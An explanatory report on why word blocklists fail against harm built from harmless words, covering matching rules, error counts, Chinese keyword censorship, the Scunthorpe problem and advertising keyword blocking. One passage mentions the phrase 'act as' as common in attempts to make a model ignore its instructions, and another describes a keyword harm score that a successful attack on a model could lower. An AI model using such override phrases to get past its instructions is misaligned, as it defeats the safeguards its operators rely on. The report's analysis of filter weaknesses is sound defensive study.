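# Why word blocklists fail against harm built from benign parts

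## How a word blocklist works

A word blocklist is a list of words or strings of letters that the operator of a website, chat service or AI system wants to keep out. A filter program stops or flags any text that contains an entry on the list. Early internet forums and chat rooms used these filters, mostly against swearing and spam, and newer services still use them. But ordinary words can combine into a threat, an insult or a dangerous instruction, which the filter misses because none of the individual words is on the list.

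### Where operators use lists

Word blocklists are commonly used in live chat because messages arrive faster than moderators can read them. Discord, a chat service on which communities run their own servers, lets each server create three lists of up to 1,000 keywords and provides ready-made lists of slurs, sexual terms and profanity. Twitch streamers can use a blocklist alongside the machine-learning filter that *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited. YouTube lets creators block words in comments. But one creator in *Promptimizer* (2025), whose channel covers natural disasters, found that YouTube's own tools caught only "basic common negative comments" and built a separate filter for conspiracy theories. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter among the platforms that let users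 set their own word filters.

Cloud companies also sell blocklists as a service. Microsoft accepts up to 10,000 terms and presents them as an addition to its trained classifiers, for items specific to one customer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has the same limit for custom entries, and each entry can be up to three words long, according to its *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists the word filter alongside filters for harmful categories, forbidden topics and personal data.

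Blocklists are also used in AI gateways, which are programs that sit between an application and the language model it calls and check what passes in each direction. The LiteLLM gateway comes with keyword lists for subjects such as violence and self-harm, and its sample configuration places them in front of a GPT-6 model. Red Hat's *Guardrails* describes the same filter at work on a Red Hat demonstration platform. A blocklist can also be applied before a model exists. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used 6,178 terms to screen documents for a model's training data. Advertising is an older use. To find videos that a brand might not want its advertisements to run on, *Customized video filtering on YouTube* (2019) started from more than 400 offensive words and phrases, to which the brand could add its own.

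Word blocklists are appealing partly because they are fast. According to PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the manual page for another gateway, scanning a typical input for 100 words takes about 10 microseconds, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. LiteLLM's filter runs on the operator's own machine, so the operator pays no outside service and sends it no text. *Hate speech detection* (MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues, 2019) calls keyword methods "fast and straightforward to understand" before listing their failings. Anyone can read the rules, and when a user complains, the operator can point to the exact entry that matched. PromptGate prints that entry in its error message, which helps with debugging but also reveals it to the sender. PromptGate recommends lists for things like codenames and competitors' names, but advises against them for a subject as broad as politics.

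### One message through the filter

Suppose the moderators of a film club's chat server have put the word "spoiler" on the blocklist because members keep giving away endings. Someone then types "Huge SP0ILER: the captain dies", with a zero in place of the letter O.

The filter begins by normalising the text, which means bringing different spellings of a word to one form. It changes capitals to small letters, so SP0ILER becomes sp0iler. According to *Filters*, the guide to Stream's moderation service for app developers, normalising also converts the codes that web pages use for letters back into letters and removes invisible characters, which a sender can put inside a word without changing how it looks. An optional check undoes leet speak, the use of digits and symbols in place of letters, so that the filter treats sp0iler as spoiler. Without this check, the message goes through. Another optional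 check treats singular and plural as the same word. Stream does not convert letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, so words disguised with them can still get through.

Then the filter splits the text at spaces and punctuation into tokens, which here are whole words (*huge*, *spoiler*, *the*, *captain*, *dies*). This works for English but fails in languages that don't put spaces between words. In the discussion below the *Watched Words Reference Guide*, which covers the blocklist in the widely installed forum program Discourse, a user reported that the listed word "test" matched in "你 test 好" but not after the spaces were removed. The operator also has to decide how much text the filter reads at once. The gateway in API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails* reads one segment of structured content at a time, so it misses a listed phrase that a user splits across two messages.

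The filter looks up the tokens in the list, finds *spoiler* and reports a hit. PromptGate stops at the first hit because nothing later in the message could change the result.

The operator chooses what happens after a match. Discourse can refuse the post and show its author an error, publish it with the listed word masked by black squares, hide it until a staff member approves it, or publish it and notify the moderators. Discord can also temporarily bar the sender from posting. API7 and AWS offer a mode that only records the match, and API7 suggests using it to see how a rule behaves on live traffic before enforcing it. Wrongly refusing a post is more serious than wrongly masking a word, because the post never appears. Discord therefore recommends blocking slurs outright but alerting moderators to more subjective content, so that a person can read the message in context.

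### Whole words and substrings

The film club's filter looked for whole words. Many filters can look for substrings instead, that is, for a listed string anywhere in the text, including the inside of a longer word. On Discord the moderator switches between the two with an asterisk. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, a page for developers, defines four kinds of match, and Discord's guide for moderators illustrates them with the word "cat":

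| Entry on the list | What matches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | the whole word | "cat" |
| `cat*` | words that start with it | "catching", "caterpillar" |
| `*cat` | words that end with it | "bobcat", "copycat" |
| `*cat*` | the string anywhere | "scathing", "locate" |

Moderators add asterisks to catch people who evade a filter by attaching extra characters to a listed word. But asterisks can also block harmless words that contain the listed one, as the last row of the table shows. Discord warns that a filter meant to block "cat" can also block "locate". Moderators call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

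Products differ in whether they match whole words or substrings. The filter in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* matches whole words unless the operator changes a setting. PromptGate always matches substrings, so blocking "foo" also blocks "foobar". LiteLLM's ready-made categories match single words as whole words and phrases as substrings, which produces some odd matches. For example, the sample list in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* contains the phrase "act as", which is common in attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Under LiteLLM's rule, that phrase would match inside "contact assistance".

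Mastodon, a social network, checks the neighbouring characters to decide whether a match is a whole word. If a listed phrase begins with a letter or digit, the match does not count when the character just before it is also a letter or digit. The same rule applies to the end of the phrase and the character just after it. "House" therefore matches in "house!" but not in "lighthouse", where a *t* comes before the *h*.

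### The rule as a formula

Write *B* for the blocklist and *x* for a text that the filter has already normalised and split. The filter computes

> f(x) = 1 if any token of x is in B, and f(x) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the filter acts and 0 that the text goes through. If the list has phrases on it, the tokens of *x* must include runs of neighbouring words as well as single ones. For a substring filter, they include every run of characters in the text.

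A word blocklist checks only which tokens occur in a message. It does not account for who wrote the message, what came before it, or how one word affects the meaning of another. Operators can add some of this context outside the list, as Discord does by letting moderators exempt certain users or channels, but the list itself stays the same.

Microsoft's tutorial puts the words "bleed" and "blood" on a blocklist and tests the sentence "I want to beat you till you bleed". The filter catches this threat because it contains "bleed", and it would catch "my gums bleed when I floss" for the same reason. If the threat is shortened to "I want to beat you", *f(x)* falls to 0 because "beat" is not on the list. Adding "beat" would also block harmless sentences such as "I want to beat my friend at chess".

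### Counting the errors

A filter can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a harmless text that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Suppose the film club reads back through 1,000 messages and finds that 50 of them gave away an ending. (The counts are invented.)

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away an ending | 20 | 30 (false negatives) | 50 |
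| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 20 out of 30, or about 67%. The filter classified 960 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 96%, but a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 95%. Researchers prefer to report recall and precision because the overall success rate is uninformative when harm is rare.

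Lengthening the list usually raises recall but lowers precision. If the club adds the word "dies", the filter might catch 10 more giveaways but also block 60 harmless messages about plants, batteries and other films. Recall would rise to 60% and precision would drop to 30%. MacAvaney and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for hate speech. A list of only racial slurs would have high precision but low recall. Adding words such as "trash" and "swine", which are hateful only some of the time, would catch more hate speech but cause too many false alarms.

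Both errors can be bad enough to reverse a measurement. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) examined a keyword score meant to measure how harmful a language model's answers were. The score matched substrings, so "harm" counted in "harmless" and "drug" in "drugstore". A refusal that called the request "harmful and illegal" and used the word "address" scored 30, while a dangerous answer that used none of the listed terms scored 0. A successful attack on the model could therefore lower the score by eliminating refusals, which contained listed terms.

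### Disguised words and compositional harm

There are two possible reasons why the film club's filter missed the 30 giveaways, and they need very different remedies.

Some senders disguise a listed word with spellings such as "sp0iler" or "s.p.o.i.l.e.r", which people can still read. Once someone notices a disguise, the operator can block it with better normalising or more entries, but the sender can then try a new spelling. Keeping up is tiring for the people who maintain the lists. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of abuse aimed at disabled people on social media, one participant described "constantly updating" her word filters with new variations.

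Other messages contain no listed word in any spelling. "The captain dies in the last scene" spoils the film for anyone who has not seen it. Each of its words is a *benign part*, meaning a word, picture or request that is harmless on its own and in common use. The message is a mild case of *compositional harm*, which is harm that lies in the combination of benign parts. The moderators have no good entry to add to the blocklist. Blocking "captain" or "dies" would stop many ordinary messages about films, and blocking the full phrase "the captain dies" would not stop "they bury the captain at sea".

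More serious cases follow the same pattern. MacAvaney and colleagues point to "build that wall", which is literally about construction but which some people in the United States hear as a condemnation of immigrants. *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?* gives the example of someone mentioning gas chambers in reply to a Jewish person, which is plainly antisemitic but contains no slur.

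From here on, this report covers compositional harm, although the line between it and disguise is not perfectly sharp. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* reports that white supremacists have used company names, including "Google" and "Yahoo", in place of ethnic slurs. As in a disguise, they replace one word with another, but the replacement is correctly spelled and harmless when nearly anyone else uses it. If a moderator added "Google" to the blocklist, the filter would block the slur along with every other message that mentions the company.

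## Why a list of words cannot represent what a sentence means

"The captain dies in the last scene" gives away an ending, although none of its words does so alone. Philosophers of language explain this with the *principle of compositionality*, which holds that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls the principle "a fundamental presupposition of most contemporary work" in semantics, the study of meaning. A blocklist checks for particular words but doesn't account for how they are put together.

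One of the encyclopedia's example sentences is "Caesar conquered Gaul". If the two names are swapped, the same three words make a false statement. Structure can matter even when the order stays the same. "Big dogs and cats" can mean that all the animals are big or that only the dogs are, depending on whether "big" modifies "dogs and cats" or just "dogs".

The main argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. They know a limited number of words and some ways of combining them, which is enough to understand a practically unlimited number of sentences. The same ability lets a sender write a threat that nobody has written before and expect the reader to understand it, while the operator's list contains only what somebody has already thought of.

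Some philosophers reject the principle because the meaning of some sentences seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though the words in them show no such dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that in a fully compositional language, the meaning of a sentence could not depend directly on what someone said earlier in the conversation. On either view, what a speaker merely implies goes beyond what the words and grammar supply. The dispute makes little difference to a blocklist, because if the critics are right, a filter needs even more information than the words and their arrangement.

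Operators have tried to extend blocklists by listing combinations of words, or by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights. Both methods can do things a plain blocklist cannot, but neither recovers the meaning of the sentence.

### Single words

Suppose a chat service has 1,000 messages to sort. The word *a* appears without *b* in 200 of them, *b* appears without *a* in 100, both appear in 10, and neither appears in the other 690. Only the 10 messages with both words are harmful. For instance, *a* could be "sell" and *b* could be "liver", which are ordinary words apart but might together offer a human organ. Suppose also that the other words in the messages give no clue. The operator then has four possible lists:

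| Words on the list | Messages flagged | Harmful messages caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| *a* | 210 | 10 | 100% | 4.8% |
| *b* | 110 | 10 | 100% | 9.1% |
| *a* and *b* | 310 | 10 | 100% | 3.2% |

Listing *b* alone is the best way to catch anything, and even then 10 out of every 11 flagged messages are harmless.

A blocklist filter flags a text if at least one of its tokens is on the list. If it flags a message that consists only of *a* and *b*, then *a* or *b* must be on the list, so the filter also flags every harmless message that contains the listed word without the other.

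If two texts each pass a filter that blocks single words, joining them with a space produces a text that also passes, because it contains no new words. An operator who wants every benign part to pass must therefore let through everything that people can build from those parts.

Single-word lists also block harmless sentences, because adding words to a flagged text can never unflag it. If "idiot" is on the list, the filter blocks "you are an idiot", but also "he called me an idiot and I want to report him" and "nobody here is an idiot". Quotation and negation change what a sentence means by adding words around "idiot", but the filter still matches that word.

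*Missing Links* (2023), a study of search censorship in China by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, used this weakness to measure censorship. On Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site, a minus sign in front of a term excludes results that contain it. The researchers searched for posts that contained "the" but not a politically sensitive name. Such posts certainly exist, so if the site returned nothing, its filter must have reacted to the excluded name. Bing's filter ignored excluded terms, so it must have taken account of the search syntax, which a plain list of strings cannot do.

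An operator can get around the problem by adding exceptions. The web filter e2guardian, whose settings file OpenWrt publishes for its router software, has lists of both banned phrases and exceptions. An exception for "I want to report him" would let through the complaint about being called an idiot. But anyone who learned of the exception could get an insult through by adding the same words.

### Combinations of words

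In the example of the 1,000 messages, the operator could write a rule that applies only when *a* and *b* both appear. It would flag the 10 harmful messages and nothing else, for a recall and precision of 100%. If each rule *R* is a set of words, the filter computes

> g(x) = 1 if x contains every word of at least one rule R, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

A blocklist rule can combine several words, though in an ordinary blocklist each rule has only one. The e2guardian filter, for example, lets its operator block combinations of search terms. The operator writes the words of each rule in alphabetical order, joined by plus signs, and the rule blocks any search that contains all of them in any order.

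Rules that block combinations of words are hard to write because there are so many possible combinations. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion sets of three. The operator only has to list the harmful ones, but somebody has to work out which those are. A reviewer who judged one combination per second, nonstop, would need about 40 years for the pairs and 660,000 years for the sets of three. In practice, operators write rules for combinations they have already seen or can guess.

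Many word combinations also appear in both harmful and harmless sentences, so neither blocking nor allowing them is always right. "Sell" and "liver" occur together in an offer to sell a human organ and in a butcher's advertisement. Requiring a third word might separate the two cases, but the list would then miss offers that don't use it.

### Keyword combinations in Chinese censorship

WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, has used this kind of filter on a very large scale, and Citizen Lab has studied its rules in unusual detail. The targets are mostly political, so what WeChat blocks is often not harmful in any ordinary sense, but an operator could use the same kind of rules against threats or illegal sales.

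Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked by pasting them into WeChat group chats, a few hundred at a time. When a batch failed to arrive, the researchers tested halves of it to find the cause. Some words passed when sent individually but not when sent together. Of the 174 entries they found that triggered blocking, 95 were phrases and 79 were such combinations.

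One combination consisted of "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement". June 4 is the anniversary of the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The combination was so broad that WeChat blocked a test message whose writer had a birthday on June 4, was a student and was reading a book about democracy movements. Another entry, the phrase "June 4 Memorial", was too narrow to catch an obvious reference to the memorial. WeChat blocked the phrase as a continuous string but delivered "Today is June fourth, I will go to the memorial".

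*Managing the Message* (Crete-Nishihata, Ruan and colleagues, 2017) points out that rules with more words are more precise. Around the Communist Party congress of October 2017, WeChat blocked messages that contained both "19th Party Congress" and "leak", but delivered the two terms when the researchers sent them separately. Near the end of the congress, it had a three-part rule aimed at criticism of how few women held high office in the party. WeChat also blocked neutral references to official policies such as the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure abroad. The researchers could not tell whether the company was overblocking to avoid a reprimand or following a government strategy.

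The coronavirus outbreak produced many more rules. In *Censored Contagion*, Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata (2020) sent news articles to a group chat of their own test accounts. Whenever the account with a Chinese phone number didn't receive an article, they removed text until only what was needed to trigger the filter remained. They found 132 blocked combinations about the outbreak in January 2020 and another 384 in the first half of February. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) brought the collection to 2,174 keywords by May.

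One rule had five components: "pneumonia", "Li Keqiang" (the premier at the time), "Wuhan", "premier" and "Beijing". Even together, these terms could appear in either an attack on the premier's handling of the outbreak or a state news report about his work. They narrow down the subject but don't show what the writer thinks of it. Ruan and colleagues counted 51 combinations that made neutral references to policies that the authorities had already confirmed or that media available in mainland China had reported. If the censors wanted to stop only criticism, these rules produced false positives. But they may have wanted to prevent any discussion of the subject, in which case the rules worked as intended.

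*Missing Links* examined search engines, social networks and a shopping site. Using a database of 505,903 keywords from earlier censorship lists, the researchers found 60,774 different combinations that led platforms to remove or restrict search results. Weibo, a microblogging site, restricted searches containing "sell" and "liver", and the search engine Sogou restricted those containing "adoption" and "baby". The researchers suggest that the platforms may have been responding to police campaigns against organ trading and child trafficking. These rules target compositional harm in the strict sense, since all four words are innocent, but they also restrict searches by cooks and by couples who hope to adopt.

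The study found that Baidu's rules included 559 combinations containing the character for Xi, the surname of China's president. Many were puns on his name or insulting nicknames. Bing had one rule, which restricted every search containing that character and affected more searches about Xi than all of Baidu's rules did. An operator who wants to spare harmless searches has to write and maintain hundreds of narrow rules, and will still miss new nicknames.

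### The same words in a different order

Suppose someone asks a chat group what to do about a man lying injured in the street, and two people reply:

> You should not hurt him, you should help him.
>
> You should not help him, you should hurt him.

The two replies contain the same words the same number of times, but "hurt" and "help" have changed places. A filter that checks only which words occur, or how often, must therefore treat both replies the same way, so it either blocks the good advice or lets the bad advice through. Checking for longer combinations of words does not help, because any set of words in one reply is also in the other.

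The operator could make the rules sensitive to order. *Missing Links* allowed for such rules when it modelled the search filters. For example, a rule with "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" in that order would catch "Xi Jinping gif" but not "gif of Xi Jinping". For the injured man, a rule with "not", "help" and "hurt" in that order catches the bad advice but not the good advice.

However, the new rule also catches "do not just help him, find out who hurt him", and it misses "hurt him, do not help him". There are also more possible rules, because three different words can be ordered in six ways, which turns the 21 trillion sets of three into about 125 trillion sequences. Because the rule allows other words in between, it still blocks someone who quotes the bad advice to condemn it.

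### Weighted words

Another kind of filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights for a whole text and blocks the text if the total is above a limit. The web filter in Diladele's *Deep Content Inspection* works this way. Common words have a weight of zero, sexual terms have positive weights, and more explicit terms have higher weights. In e2guardian, phrases about "good" subjects can also have negative weights. The suggested limits in its settings file are 50 for young children, 100 for older children and 160 for young adults.

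Weights can handle the 1,000 messages without a pair rule. If *a* and *b* each weigh 1 and the limit is 1.5, the filter passes either word alone but blocks the two together, which score 2. This takes only one number for each word in the vocabulary, whereas there might be millions of pair rules. A word with a negative weight can also bring a text back under the limit. Suppose a sex education page containing the word "anatomy" scores 70 against a limit of 50. If the operator gives "anatomy" a weight of −30, the page scores 40 and passes. A pornographic page that scores 70 would also pass if its owner added "anatomy" to it.

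What a weighted sum cannot do is let one word reverse the effect of another. Take four pieces of advice about the injured man, two of them good and two bad. Write *h* for the weight of "help", *u* for "hurt", *m* for "him", *n* for the combined weight of "do" and "not", and *t* for the limit. To sort the advice correctly, the filter has to satisfy four conditions:

| Advice | What the filter should do | Condition |
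|---|---|---|
| "help him" | let it through | h + m ≤ t |
| "do not help him" | block it | n + h + m > t |
| "hurt him" | block it | u + m > t |
| "do not hurt him" | let it through | n + u + m ≤ t |

"Help him" stays within the limit and "do not help him" goes over it. Their scores differ only by *n*, the combined weight of "do" and "not", so *n* must be greater than zero. But "hurt him" goes over the limit and "do not hurt him" stays within it, so *n* must also be less than zero. No number is both, so no choice of weights and limit can sort all four phrases correctly.

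Logicians call this pattern *exclusive or*. The advice is bad if it contains exactly one of "hurt" and a negation, and good if it contains both or neither. A fixed weight for "not" shifts every total in the same direction, but how "not" changes a sentence's meaning depends on the word it applies to.

Weights can classify at most three of the four phrases correctly. If "hurt" weighs 1, "not" weighs −1, the other words weigh 0 and the filter blocks scores above 0.5, it correctly blocks "hurt him" and passes "help him" and "do not hurt him". But it wrongly passes "do not help him", which gets the lowest score of the four, −1, and is therefore rated the safest.

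The operator can fix this by also weighting pairs of words. Suppose "hurt" adds 1, "not" together with "help" adds 1, "not" together with "hurt" subtracts 1, and the limit stays at 0.5. The filter now classifies all four pieces of advice correctly. But "you should not hurt him, you should help him" contains all three words, so it scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the filter blocks it. The reply with "hurt" and "help" exchanged means the opposite but also scores 1, because the filter ignores word order.

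Rating words and calculating dependencies between them also makes a filter hard to maintain. The word lists in Intra2net's *Web Content Filter* contain both, and according to the manual, this makes them so complex to edit that customers cannot change them. The lists are also harder for the operator to read than a plain blocklist.

None of these proofs applies to a trained model that reads a whole sentence in order, although such a model can still make similar mistakes.

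### Why lists still work some of the time

A defender of blocklists could accept all three proofs and still object that they matter little in practice, because real messages are not written to defeat a filter. Some words turn up mostly in abuse, so a list of them will catch a good deal of abuse without representing what any message means. The filter needs only that correlation, much as a doctor can use a fever as a sign of infection without knowing which infection it is.

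This is a fair objection. The proofs show that a list must make some errors if people write certain sentences, but not how often people write them, which has to be measured. In a community where hardly anyone quotes or discusses insults, the problem with quotation may cause very few errors.

But the correlation depends on how people currently use words, and they can change that. Suppose a forum has 1,000 messages, 50 of them abusive, and one insulting word appears in 40 of the abusive messages and 10 harmless ones. Blocking that word gives a recall of 80% and a precision of 80%. The people who wrote 30 of those 40 abusive messages then notice the filter and agree on a substitute. If nothing else changes, the list now catches only 10 of the 50 abusive messages, so recall falls to 20%. It still flags the same 10 harmless messages, so precision falls to 50%.

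The operator can add the substitute to the list. If it is a rare word, this works until the abusers choose another. If it is an ordinary word that appears in 200 other harmless messages, recall goes back up to 80%, but the filter now flags 250 messages to catch 40, and precision drops to 16%. (These counts are invented too.)

Switching to a new code word takes some effort. The sender needs a reason to avoid the filter and readers who will understand the word, so a stranger who swears in anger may not bother. A group whose members talk every day can switch easily.

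The correlation between a word and the content a filter targets can also change without anyone trying to evade the filter. After a protest on Sitong Bridge in Beijing, *Missing Links* found a rule that restricted searches containing the character for "bridge". The word had been harmless before the protest, and most people who searched for it afterwards were presumably still looking for information about bridges.

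During the coronavirus outbreak, WeChat's censors had to deal with people deliberately writing "someone" when they meant Xi Jinping. In February 2020, Ruan and colleagues found that WeChat was blocking messages that contained both "someone" and "himself", whoever they were about.

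## Innocent text that gets blocked

Some of the reasons a blocklist can stop harmless text are much easier to fix than others. A better matching rule will let through the name of a town that contains an obscenity. But no matching rule helps a person whose surname is on the list, or a newspaper that needs a listed word to report a shooting.

### Letters inside a longer word

In April 1996, Doug Blackie tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL, but the registration program rejected his home town, Scunthorpe, because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter on the dangers of computer systems, after various discussions with AOL's staff in Dublin he found that he could register as a resident of "Sconthorpe". *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) quotes an AOL spokeswoman who told the local newspaper that the company had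 "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while technicians worked on removing the block. Douglas Kuntz, who helped run AOL's forums, could not use his surname on the service either.

Other companies made the same mistake for decades. In 2004, Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter against pornography, blocked the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" ends in "sex". Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, defended the filter by saying that people who switched it on mostly accepted some overblocking. That may well be true, but the archaeologists had not chosen the filter and could lose visitors because of it.

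In 2016, Facebook would not let the band October Drift pay to promote posts about a concert in Scunthorpe. Griffin (2016) reported in *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them* that anyone could still use the name in an ordinary post, and the filter blocked it only when a user tried to pay for promotion. Facebook approved the band's posts on appeal, but often approved last-minute announcements only after the concert was over. The band explained the fault in every appeal, but Facebook never corrected it, so each new promoted post about the town needed another appeal.

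In May 2020, the government adviser Dominic Cummings dominated British news for almost a week, but his name never appeared in Twitter's list of trending topics because an anti-pornography filter blocked the first letters of his surname. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* (2020) quotes the *Guardian*'s finding that misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead. Twitter suggested these to users typing the name correctly, which helped the misspellings trend.

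Filters that replace words instead of blocking them can produce nonsense. Techdirt's *The Scunthorpe Problem, And Why AI Is Not A Silver Bullet* gives the example of "the Lincoln Buttbuttination", which a program produced by replacing every "ass" with "butt".

Whole-word matching prevents nearly all of these errors, since blocklists don't include "Scunthorpe" or "Sussex". However, it relies on spaces and punctuation to separate words, and hashtags, usernames and web addresses often run words together. A whole-word filter treats "#dominiccummings" as a single word and allows it, but it also allows a hashtag that joins an obscenity to someone's name. This is one reason operators still match substrings in names and hashtags.

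Some products offer settings in between. Built In's *Facebook FAIL* (2016), a post promoting a commercial filter called CleanSpeak, describes four, with "smurf" standing in for a swear word:

| Setting | What counts as a match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | the entry anywhere, even among random characters | "abcdsmurfefg123" |
| Embeddable | the entry alone, or next to a dictionary word or number | "smurfhead" |
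| Non-embeddable | the entry alone, including disguised spellings | "smurrrf" |
| Exact match | the entry alone, spelled exactly as listed | "smurf" |

The post recommends searching a dictionary for each entry before choosing how to match it. A search for "ass" returns 550 results, so matching it everywhere would block many innocent words, while "smurf" returns none. The embeddable setting lets "Scunthorpe" through because the letters on either side of the obscenity, "s" and "horpe", are not words. But if "cock" were on the list, the same rule would block "cocktail" and "cockpit", because "tail" and "pit" are words. It would probably also block the surname of Wendy Cockcroft, who commented on Techdirt's article that she has to alter her name on some platforms. The stricter settings would allow her name but miss insults made by joining two words.

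Griffin says the usual remedy is a list of exceptions. Exempting "Scunthorpe" lets through almost no abuse, because hardly anyone uses the town's name as an insult. But operators tend to find out that they need an exception when somebody complains, so people with rare surnames may wait a long time for theirs.

Whole-word matching and exceptions don't work when a name is itself a listed word. In 2008, the American Family Association's news site automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual" in a report about the sprinter Tyson Gay. The article then said that "Homosexual pulled way up, way too soon" in an opening heat. Whole-word matching would still have replaced the name, an exception for "Gay" would have disabled the rule, and an exception for "Tyson Gay" would have missed this sentence, which gave only the surname. The filter could treat "Gay" with a capital letter as a name, but then it would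 also pass the ordinary word at the start of a sentence. Most filters ignore capitalization anyway, so that people can't evade them by changing it.

### Ordinary words with several senses

"Shot" can refer to a killing, a vaccination, a photograph or an attempt at a goal. Even a filter that matches the word perfectly can't distinguish these meanings. The most expensive known errors of this kind occur in online advertising.

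When a reader opens a news page, an automated auction often decides which advertisement appears. Many advertisers don't want their ads beside stories about death or crime, so they give their bidding software a list of keywords to avoid. If the page's address or text contains one, the software does not bid. The article stays online, but the publisher earns less from it.

In 2025, Reuters and Integral Ad Science, a company that rates pages for advertisers, measured how often a typical keyword list would block harmless articles. They tested pages that the company's machine-learning tool had rated as low or medium risk and found that the list would block 54% of the news pages and 4.27% of the lifestyle pages, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*. These figures are *false positive rates*, the share of harmless items that a filter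 blocks. The film club's filter had a false positive rate of about 1%, blocking 10 of 950 harmless messages.

One of the lifestyle articles was about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* and had "shot" in its web address. Phil Andraos, a Reuters executive, added that lists containing "fire" block everything about the band Arcade Fire. Some advertisers listed "Paris" after the 2019 Notre-Dame fire and never removed it, so five years later they were avoiding coverage of the Paris Olympics.

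The affected lifestyle pages made up about 13.5% of the section's advertising views, so they must have been popular. A few words also caused much of the blocking. Integral Ad Science estimates that replacing seven common keywords with its own tool would reduce the blocked content by 58%.

That estimate comes from a company that sells a replacement, and the study involved no real advertising campaigns. The company also told AdExchanger that keywords alone account for only 0.25% of the advertisements blocked or shown through its platform. The two figures are compatible because the 54% would apply to Reuters news pages if an advertiser used a typical list, while the 0.25% covers every kind of page and all the company's clients, including those that use no keywords. Andraos nevertheless believes that most advertisers still rely on long lists, but neither company published figures that would show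 whether this is true.

Digiday, a trade publication, reported a similar test by the British newspaper company Reach. Reach searched 3,000 articles it had published in one day for three words that often appear on blocklists, "Manchester", "shot" and "strip", and found at least one of them in 15% of the articles. Its machine-learning tool rated 89% of its new articles as safe, which leaves 11% unsafe. If both figures cover the same articles, a blocklist of those three words would wrongly block at least 4% of the articles, even if every unsafe article contained one of the words. The true figure is probably higher, since Manchester is a city of half a million people and most news from there is harmless.

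The media company VICE (2021) examined pages that a technology advertiser's blocklist had flagged and found that an Oracle tool rated 93% of them as safe, so by that measure the list had a precision of 7%. Hundreds of the flagged pages were technology stories related to the advertiser's own campaign, so the list kept its ads away from readers the advertiser wanted to reach.

All of these tests assume that the comparison tool is right, but there is good reason to doubt that. Smith, Grossman and colleagues collected the ratings that three leading companies had given to 3,219 articles from 51 news sites in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*. On the 329 articles that only Oracle and Integral Ad Science had rated, the two disagreed about 30% of the time. Integral Ad Science rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs. So the 54% and 93% figures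 might be quite different if the tests used another company's tool. Still, the tools would have to be extremely inaccurate for a list that blocks Arcade Fire to be accurate.

Estimates of the total cost are rougher. CHEQ's *Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) describes lists of up to 3,000 words. Its widely repeated estimate is that careless keyword blocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned about $12 billion from digital advertising. CHEQ sells a competing product, and any estimate of lost revenue has to assume what advertisers would have paid for the pages they avoided.

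### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. Someone who calls a neighbour an idiot uses the word, while someone who writes that "idiot" comes from a Greek word for a private citizen mentions it and insults nobody. Teachers, reporters, moderators and victims of abuse all have to mention words they would not use. Twitch's filter, which a later section covers, blocked educational text for mentioning such words.

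Techdirt's article about bad filters attracted a comment arguing that words for parts of the body should no longer be taboo. Techdirt's own filter held the comment for moderation until the site's editor released it. The commenter found this very funny, but the same kind of filter on a complaint form could stop a victim from reporting an insult.

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people often don't consider text hateful even when it contains a word from a list of hate terms. The study used about 25,000 tweets that contained terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The majority label was "hateful" for only 5% of the tweets and "offensive" for 76%.

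A filter built from that dictionary would therefore have had a precision of about 5% against hate speech. For an operator who wanted to stop all offensive language, the same filter would have had a precision of about 81% on the same tweets. Most of the supposed errors were crude language that the labellers did not consider hateful, rather than quotations by teachers or reporters. Some came from people quoting rap lyrics or from friends using a slur among themselves. Other labellers might draw the line between "hateful" and "offensive" differently.

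Quotation marks don't solve the problem. People often mention a word without them, and someone who wanted to insult a neighbour could add them.

News reports raise a similar problem because a report of an attack has to describe it. In the ratings that Smith, Grossman and colleagues collected, at least one company marked 52% of the articles from general news sites as unsafe, compared with 33% from sites on a single subject such as business. These companies use machine learning as well as rules, so word lists don't explain all of these ratings. Some advertisers may want to avoid even the most careful report of a murder, and for them the rating is correct. But an advertiser who only wants to avoid content that promotes violence will lose a lot of journalism. According to Oracle, "coronavirus" was the second most blocked keyword in February 2020, when readers were looking for news about the disease.

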